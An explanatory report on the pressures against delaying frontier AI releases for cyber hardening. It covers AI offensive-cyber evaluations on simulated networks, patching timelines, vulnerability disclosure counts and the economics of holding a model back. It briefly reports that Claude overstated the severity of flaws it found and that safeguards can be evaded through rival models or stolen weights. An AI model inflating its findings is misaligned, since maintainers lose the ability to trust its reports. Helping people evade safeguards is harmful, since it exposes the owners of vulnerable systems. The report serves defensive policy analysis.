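# Competitive and geopolitical pressure against delaying frontier AI releases for cyber hardening

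## What is a deployment hold for cyber hardening?

A deployment hold is a period in which a developer or government withholds a finished AI model from ordinary customers. The holds discussed here apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. By 2026, these models could find and exploit software flaws faster than people were repairing them. A hold for cyber hardening would keep the newest model back while the people who run important computer systems make those systems harder to attack by repairing flaws, replacing old software, tightening settings and improving detection.

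In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old mistake in the code of OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being hard to break into. The mistake let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A flaw that an attacker can use is a vulnerability, and the code or sequence of messages that uses it is an exploit. The OpenBSD flaw was also a zero-day, because the system's own maintainers did not know about it. Anthropic reported it to them and they wrote a patch, which is a corrected piece of code. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details only after allowing time for a repair.

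A patch protects a machine only once its owner installs it. The patch lag is the time from a flaw's discovery until the systems in use have the repair. During that time, an attacker who learns of the flaw can use it on any machine without the patch. AI also speeds up the writing of exploits. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits.

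Finding the OpenBSD flaw takes the same skill whether the finder plans to exploit it or report it. The same model can therefore serve both attackers and defenders, and a developer cannot easily leave out the skill that makes it dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sees cyberattack skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. So a company that holds back a model because of its hacking ability also holds back the programming ability that most of its customers want to buy.

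### How far the models have come

The AI Security Institute measures this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry an attack through to the end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

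No model had finished The Last Ones, one of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, before April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, according to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed the institute's other range, which the earlier version had failed to do in April.

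The institute also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that projection. At the 4.7-month rate, if a developer waited six months while its rivals continued, the frontier's horizon would grow to about 2.4 times its length.

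The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The range follows many good practices of cyber defense, and its builders did not deliberately add a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. The AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1, less than eight months after Mythos Preview was announced.

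These runs overstate what a member of the public could do with the same model. The institute tested without the models' cyber safeguards, which normally stop users from getting harmful help. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result is closer to what a thief with a copy of the model, or a customer who had got past the safeguards, could do to a company with good defenses but no one monitoring its network. Zero Energy's defenses stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but neither of the two later models, so a repair program has to prepare for the models that will exist when it finishes. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that this progress changes the risk for all organizations.

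### The case for waiting

The argument for a hold has three premises: a new model makes attacks easier, defenders can use the wait to make repairs, and attackers don't get an equivalent model first. If any of these is false, the hold achieves little.

There is good evidence that attacks are getting cheaper, including the prices on Zero Energy and tests by Irregular, a company that sets models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63% success rate for that model on the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% against 17% on the hard ones, though neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. In November 2026 the NCSC said that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and that AI was cutting attackers' costs, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*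 (2026). But the agency found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and it attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers would still have those tools during a hold on the next model.

Defenders are finding and fixing more vulnerabilities. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the maintainers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The kernel is the core of the software on most of the world's servers. But patches still have to be installed after they are written, and defenders work under constraints that attackers do not share. In September, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology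 officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defenses struggle to keep pace (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). If Chismon is right, a month of waiting would produce less repair than the technology could in principle deliver in that time.

The last premise depends on how soon attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. A delay gives defenders time at most until the developer releases its model or attackers get an equivalent one through a rival's release, a theft or a free download, whichever comes first. If attackers get one first, further waiting loses the developer sales and protects nobody. The available estimates of this gap are short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's tests within weeks. The institute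 found open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. It warned that this did not predict how soon they would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview made. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

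### Five kinds of delay

News coverage uses "delay" and "pause" for measures that stop quite different things.

| Delay | What stops | Who can use the model meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training delay | Training of the next model | Nobody, since it does not exist yet |
| Limits on internal use | Some of the developer's own work with a model | Staff and testers who meet stricter security rules |
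| Trusted access only | Access for ordinary customers, often with no end date | Vetted outsiders, such as security teams and makers of critical software |
| Delayed general release | The public launch, until the developer is ready | The developer, its testers and perhaps vetted outsiders |
| Government suspension | Distribution, on a state's order | Whoever the order still allows |

A training delay differs from a deployment hold because there is no finished model to keep back, and every existing model stays on sale. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, from November to January, which Lotz covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued for slowing capability growth so that risk prevention could keep up.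 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable.

OpenAI combined several measures in August 2026. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also postponed Astra's release. Within days it gave vetted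 defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of its older model, as described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

In April, by contrast, Anthropic had given selected companies and software maintainers the held model itself, Mythos Preview, which it said it did not plan to release generally. Defenders with the held model can look for the flaws it would find, only some of which they could find with an older model.

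Governments can also impose a delay, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government a standing power to block or reverse a release if outside testing finds unacceptable risk in cybersecurity or three other areas.

### Waiting for whom?

A developer may hold back a release until others have secured the world's computer systems, or until its own safeguards and security are ready. Reports and companies often conflate these two reasons.

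Anthropic presented its April program as a head start for defenders, the first of these purposes. But it made offering Mythos-class models (those with cyber abilities at least equal to Mythos Preview's) to ordinary users conditional on progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic didn't specify how much repair would be enough to end the wait, and thought that defending the world's infrastructure might take years.

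The hold on Astra also depended on the developer's own readiness. SecurityWeek noted that the Critical rating required additional safeguards before release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model past its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. The refusal rate did not depend on how many vulnerable machines remained. OpenAI said it then released Astra to a limited set of organizations and, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers. Anthropic's training delay was likewise meant mainly to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend.

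A safeguard covers only one company's model, so an attacker can avoid it by using a rival's model or stealing the weights. Refusals can also fail. About one in twelve of the requests in OpenAI's test got through them, although the company has monitoring as a backup. A repaired system resists the same attack whichever model the attacker uses. But a developer can build and test safeguards itself, while repairs depend on many software makers and machine owners whom no AI company controls, and nobody has agreed when the repairs would count as finished.

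Companies have therefore shown that they will sometimes delay a release until they are ready themselves. Waiting until everyone else is ready would be harder, because the developer would give up revenue for a period it could not set, and much of the benefit would go to people who never buy its products, including its competitors' customers. This raises the questions of whether any developer would accept the lost revenue and whether a rival would make the wait useless by releasing an equivalent model first.

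## How long would hardening take?

Maintainers take about two weeks, on average, to write a patch for a serious flaw that Anthropic's Mythos Preview has found. Hardening takes much longer, because someone first has to check that the flaw is real and many organizations then need months to install the patch, which some machines never get.

### From discovery to patch

A flaw goes through six stages before it stops being a danger. Someone discovers it, a person checks it, the finder reports it to the software's maker, the maker writes a patch, then distributes it in a new version, and owners install it. The best public record of the early stages comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's April program for selected defenders.

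While its partners worked on their own products, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, underpins much of the internet, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. By May 22, about six weeks after the launch, the scans had found 23,019 suspected flaws, according to Anthropic. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two grades of severity.

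Human checking was the first bottleneck. A security researcher has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report the maintainer can use. Six outside firms and a few Anthropic staff had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates with high severity ratings. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and it had another 827 confirmed ones still to report.

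Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws. The two-week average can only include flaws they had already fixed, so it is probably too short. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days its policy allows before it publishes a flaw, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it accepted that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

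Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of its coordinated vulnerability disclosure process, last updated on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's May totals to a security mailing list in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The figures below cover flaws of every severity.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
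| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, reports increased by about 21 a day and patches by about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that have no known patch. That overstates the time needed, because 3,225 of the reports were sent without an outside check and some of them describe no real flaw. Still, reports have been arriving more than six times as fast as patches. The backlog of candidates awaiting a human check has also grown, and the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966.

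### How many repairs go unrecorded?

Outsiders have had trouble confirming even these numbers. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release in detail. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity then audited Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products beneath its audits, so it has some interest in an unflattering result.

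In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched. The numbers of CVEs, which are entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, also differed, with 82 in the main ledger and 70 in Anthropic's separate list. Garrity also found that Claude exaggerated severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. In 18 cases, a patch had come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. Delays in checking make this more likely because other people are searching the same code. VulnCheck had described one such case in June, in which the company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

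The gap between the two counts had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, against 1,654 duplicates. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same two months. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, the counts differ because the dashboard includes every fix that a maintainer has released, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed".

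The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably more accurate. VulnCheck's own tracker links 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is out of date. But 629 is probably too low as well, because Anthropic has to search for patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Even if the real number were twice as high, three quarters of the reports would have no patch.

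Neither count includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. Anthropic said in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Companies can fix their own code much faster than volunteers can fix the code everyone uses. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that used a weaker, publicly available model at the time, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to report flaws to another organization and wait for a reply.

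Anthropic has responded to the shortage of human checkers partly by passing the checking to software maintainers. Since October 8, maintainers have been able to request a scan and sort through the results themselves, and Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked to receive everything in bulk. The results were poor at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reviewed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent, found that 19 described no vulnerability, and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

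KIberblick runs its own, far smaller search, in which a person checks every finding and attaches proof before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is small and self-reported, but it fits the experience at curl. Careful checking gets a larger share of reported flaws fixed, but it also limits how many flaws can be dealt with during a hold.

### From patch to protected machine

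Maintainers usually fix the main copy of their code first, then copy the fix into the older versions that people still run, which is called backporting. Sometimes nobody backports the fix. The researcher Roi Nisimi has searched for security fixes that are in a project's main code but not in its released version, and discusses them in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). Attackers can read an open-source project's main code, so a fix there may show them where the flaw is before users are protected. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

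Once a patched version is released, users still have to install it, along with that month's other patches. *Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Bicer, 2026) counts 570 vulnerabilities fixed in Microsoft's update for that month alone, 61 of them critical.

Organizations were already patching more slowly before this flood. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 of them handled the flaws in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Owners have the most reason to fix these flaws. In 2025 the median time to fully patch one of them was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. They partly fixed another 58% and did nothing about 16%, according to Blizine (2026).

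Moody's, the credit rating agency, found even longer patching times, with a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for others (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data came from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and Moody's warned that patching times may have changed since.

Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, analyzed more than a billion repair records, each covering one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% of affected machines still had a flaw four weeks after CISA added it to its catalog, up from 27% in 2024. The median repair time was unchanged at nine days from detection, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. But the number of repairs needed had grown by 78% in a year, and about 9% of them, or 47 million, had no prospect of being finished soon. Abbasi concludes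 that manual patching has reached its limit, though Qualys sells tools that automate patching. The data do show that organizations fell further behind even though they completed more repairs than ever.

In *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, Zorz (2026) reports on another survey, of 1,293 firms, where between 86% and 97% of the open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. The age of the backlog is a poor measure of how quickly firms fix flaws, because a firm that fixes nearly everything in a week and never touches the rest would end up with a backlog made almost entirely of old flaws.

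### Machines that cannot simply restart

An office laptop can install an update overnight, but a controller that runs a pump or a turbine may have to stop while it updates, so the operator waits for planned maintenance, which can be months away. The operator also needs to know that the patched controller will still work with the rest of the plant, and often has to wait for the equipment maker to test it. Similarly, hospital staff can take scanners and patient monitors out of service only when no patient needs them. A faulty update to one of these devices could also do more immediate harm than the flaw it repairs.

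Patching records show some of this delay. Tenable found that energy and utilities was one of the three sectors slowest to patch a Cisco equipment flaw that spies exploited in 2024. The other two were education, and shipping and transportation. This is only one flaw, so it doesn't show how long the energy and utilities sector typically takes to patch.

The security company Securin found that 42% of the known flaws in US water supply equipment have no fix (Udinmwen, 2026, *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*). Hundreds of water controllers were also open to the internet. Contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realizing, in which case the utilities couldn't schedule maintenance for those connections. Extra weeks before a model's release would do little for these machines unless someone used the time to find them.

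### How soon attackers exploit a published flaw

Attackers use some flaws immediately and others years later. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, measured the time from publication to confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalog:

| Time from publication to confirmed exploitation | Share of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Same day or earlier | 12.9% |
| 1 to 7 days | 10.6% |
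| 8 to 30 days | 7.1% |
| 31 to 365 days | 22.6% |
| More than a year | 46.9% |

The median gap between a flaw's publication and its listing in CISA's catalog was 272 days. The long gaps partly reflect the catalog's 2021 start, since a flaw published in 2015 counts as taking about six years or more even if attackers used it at once. The true median time to exploitation is therefore probably shorter. The short gaps are more worrying for a hold, because attackers were using nearly a quarter of these flaws within a week of publication, before most organizations would have finished patching.

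AI could move more flaws into the first rows of that table. Moody's warned, based on incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, that AI agents can already exploit vulnerabilities and compromise systems within days. It added that nobody had publicly documented criminals or spies running a campaign on that scale.

The US government has shortened its own patching deadlines in response. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to patch according to risk, partly because AI may leave them less time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The shortest deadline, three days, applies when the machine is exposed to the internet and attackers are already exploiting the flaw, can fully automate the attack and can gain full control through it (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies have two weeks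 or two months to patch less dangerous flaws, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, and may put off the least dangerous ones.

The agencies have 180 days, until December 7, to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its suppliers. The three-day target is demanding, since the median organization in Verizon's study needed 43 days. The directive also does not bind owners of critical infrastructure outside the federal government, such as power grids, waterworks and hospitals. CISA only "strongly encouraged" them to follow it, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in defense communications.

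### What six weeks would buy

As a simple model for comparing these times with a hold, suppose that a patch is ready on the first day and that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days, which falls between the medians from Verizon and Moody's. The share still exposed after *t* days is then 2^(−*t*/60). That share is 62% after six weeks and falls to 5% after about 260 days.

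The result depends heavily on the halving time. The last column adds systems that never get patched, set at 9% of the total to match the long tail in the Qualys data.

| Days to patch half of what remains | Exposed after six weeks | Days until 5% remain exposed | Exposed after six weeks if 9% never get a patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43 | 51% | 186 | 55% |
| 60 | 62% | 259 | 65% |
| 87 | 72% | 376 | 74% |

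The unpatched 9% makes only a small difference at six weeks but matters much more later. In the simple model, exposure keeps halving and eventually falls below any target. With a permanent remainder, it levels off at 9%, so a hold that waited for 5% would never end. The Qualys data show that the simple model can be misleading. If 35% of machines are still vulnerable after 28 days, the halving time is about 18 days and the model predicts 5% after 80 days, but Qualys found 9% still vulnerable with no sign of repair.

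Even the 62% figure is optimistic, because patches would not be ready on the first day of a real hold. If maintainers need two weeks to write a patch, owners have only four of the six weeks to install it, and 72% of systems are still exposed at the end. Any wait for human checking would add to the delay.

An attacker often needs only one way in, so a large organization can be open to attack even when 95% of its machines are safe. If an organization has 100 systems and each has a 5% chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is more than 99%. The actual chance may be lower because real systems aren't independent, since the same staff usually patch many of them together.

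The next model arrives while hardening is still under way. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. By August 21, about four and a half months later, it was selling access to a successor, Mythos 5, through Claude Security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra two weeks earlier. In the 60-day example, about a fifth of systems would still lack a patch on August 21 for a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. At the AI Security Institute's February rate, the models' time horizon for cyber tasks would grow about three and a half times in the 260 days needed for the unpatched share to fall to 5%.

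A newer model may also find flaws that the older one missed, and those have to start at the first stage. So a six-week hold can get urgent patches onto many machines, but it can't finish the hardening before another generation of models appears.

### What could make hardening faster

AI can write patches for the flaws it finds, and one reader of Schneier's post relayed the question of why Anthropic didn't attach a patch to each report. For open-source projects, a maintainer still has to decide whether the patch is right. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), who prepares software for Gentoo Linux, describes having to work out whether submitted fixes are valid and whether they break something else. A bad patch in a widely used library can cause failures in every program that depends on it. So AI-written patches will save the most time where maintainers have good automatic tests,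 or where a company employs people to review changes to its own code. Money for reviewers would also help, and in August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

Writing patches faster doesn't shorten installation, though, which takes most of the time in the example above. Abbasi proposes letting software install patches automatically after checking that a machine is at risk. This could suit office computers and cloud servers, but it is much less suitable for a water pump or a patient monitor, where an unexpected restart is itself dangerous.

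Owners can also patch fewer flaws, starting with those most likely to be exploited. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, reports that attacks concentrate on a small share of flaws. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. If defenders could tell in advance which flaws attackers would choose, even a short hold might be enough to deal with most of the danger. But past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. Attackers used to ignore many flaws because writing an exploit took too much skilled work, and AI is making that work much easier.

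Other measures don't require anyone to know about a particular flaw. Owners can disconnect machines from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, tighten default settings and keep logs to detect intruders. Anthropic recommends several of these because they help even when a patch comes too late. For industrial equipment, Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that the time equipment stays exposed to the internet is the one timeline its owner controls. In the 60-day example, disconnecting half of the vulnerable machines would reduce the number an outsider can reach directly as much as two months of patching would. An intruder already inside the network could still attack the disconnected machines, and some equipment needs a remote connection to work.

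These steps can also protect machines that will never get a patch, if the owners know where those machines are. CISA's directive requires federal agencies to identify and tag every machine they manage or expose to the public, and a water utility would have to begin with the same inventory. None of this requires access to the newest model, so owners could start well before a developer has a model to hold back.

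## Why do competing developers release early?

A developer has already paid to train a model by the time it is finished, and each week without a release it loses sales that may go to a rival. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called this a trap, because so much money makes any restraint hard to impose. His company had to disclose its accounts to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and they show these pressures in unusual detail.

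### The pressures on Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to the end of September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million operating loss. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power rented on short contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity. It still had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it was in no danger of running out of money.

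Anthropic's future bills are far larger than its losses. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and that is roughly a year's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not its newest model is on sale, and it needs sales to keep growing to pay them.

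A developer that delays a release may also lose customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's, though seasonal demand may have contributed. Price cuts and discounts took another $600 million off revenue growth. However, PitchBook, a research firm for investors, thinks that benchmark leads shrink by half in six to 12 months while switching suppliers remains just as difficult. Its report *Anthropic* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool that companies have built into the systems that test and approve their software. Those customers are unlikely to leave over a six-week hold. But new customers who sign up with a rival during the hold will be just as hard to win back, so the developer probably loses the most business among customers who have not yet chosen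 a supplier.

AI companies also compete for investors. Analysts argued that going public before OpenAI could be decisive for Anthropic, because investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is genuinely concerned about AI but notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Now that Anthropic is listed, its shareholders still can't easily force it to release a model. The founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price makes it harder to recruit staff with stock when competitors, by Karpf's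 account, offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

A new model also helps build the next one. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in the company's software, and that a typical engineer produced about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A deployment hold gives up little of the benefit to AI development, because the developer's staff can keep using the model. Limiting internal use or delaying training gives up much more, so a company worried about falling behind has reason to prefer a deployment hold.

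### What would six weeks cost?

Revenue of $17 billion over 13 weeks is about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10% from the day of release, holding it for six weeks costs 1.3 × 0.10 × 6, or about $0.8 billion in sales. The table also shows a 37-week hold, which is roughly how long it took for the share of systems still exposed to fall to 5% in the earlier 60-day patching example.

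| Increase in revenue from the new model | Sales lost in 6 weeks | Sales lost in 37 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 30% | $2.3 billion | $14.4 billion |

Anthropic could afford the six-week hold at 10%, which would use about half a percent of its available funds. But the hold would still cost more than the entire third-quarter operating loss.

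The 10% is an assumption, and the example leaves out several factors that could raise or lower the true cost. The company had grown by the time it listed. At the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), which would put the six-week cost at about $0.9 billion. Some of those sales would be delayed rather than lost, because customers who want the model may wait for it. The lost profit also depends on computing costs. If serving the extra customers would have meant renting expensive computing power, the company saves that money, but if it has already paid for machines that sit idle, nearly all the lost revenue is lost profit.

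Customers who leave for good could matter more than any of this. Losing customers worth 1% of revenue for a year would cost about $0.7 billion, almost as much as the hold itself. A hold also shortens the model's lead over competitors. If a rival will match the model in four months, a six-week wait uses up about a third of that lead. The calculation leaves out the attacks a hold might prevent, most of which would never have affected Anthropic's accounts.

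### When would each company wait?

How much a company loses by delaying a release therefore depends heavily on what its rivals do. In the table below, companies A and B have similar models ready. The numbers are invented and show how each outcome compares with both companies releasing immediately. A's result is listed first.

| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | V, V | −2, 2 |
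| **A releases** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

If one company releases while the other waits, it takes business worth 2 from the company that waits. Waiting alone protects nobody, because attackers can use the other company's model. *V* is what each company gains if both wait, after subtracting the sales it postpones. The gains include fewer attacks on the company and its customers and less risk of blame.

If *V* is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by releasing if B waits (2 instead of 1) and also if B releases (0 instead of −2). The same is true for B, so both release and get 0, although each would get 1 if both waited. If *V* is 3, this is an assurance game, in which each company does best by waiting if the other waits, but still has to worry that the other will release.

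*V* could also be negative, since many of the people a hold protects never buy anything from either company. Both companies would then prefer to release even if a hold would greatly benefit the public, so they would have no dilemma for an agreement to solve. Only someone with power over both, such as a regulator or a court, could change the result.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gives a general condition for when a company should cooperate, based on each outcome's payoff weighted by the probability the company assigns to it. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, and *V* is 3, waiting is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and releasing is worth 2*p*. Waiting is better when *p* is above two thirds. So even in an assurance game, a company that is only 60% sure its rival will wait does better by releasing.

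They name five things that make cooperation likelier. One is trust, which is *p* itself. The other four change the payoffs, and so how much trust the companies need:

| Factor | Change to the example with *V* at 3 | Confidence A needs that B will wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No change | 67% |
| Shared upside | Both waiting is worth 4 to each company | 50% |
| Low exposure | Waiting alone costs 0.5 instead of 2 | 33% |
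| Low advantage | Releasing alone gains 1 instead of 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both releasing costs each company 1 | 50% |

A developer that delays a release for cyber hardening can lose customers to a competitor that releases first. This risk is smaller when customers are under long contracts, because they can't leave during a short delay. It is greater when two companies have nearly equal models, since whichever releases first can take more customers from the other. Fines for releasing early would reduce the advantage of doing so.

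Repeated dealings also encourage companies to cooperate, because a company that breaks an arrangement this time can expect no cooperation next time. Askell and colleagues note that this can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma payoffs more like those of an assurance game. They add that very rapid progress discourages cooperation, since a company that expects one release to decide the contest has little reason to protect its reputation.

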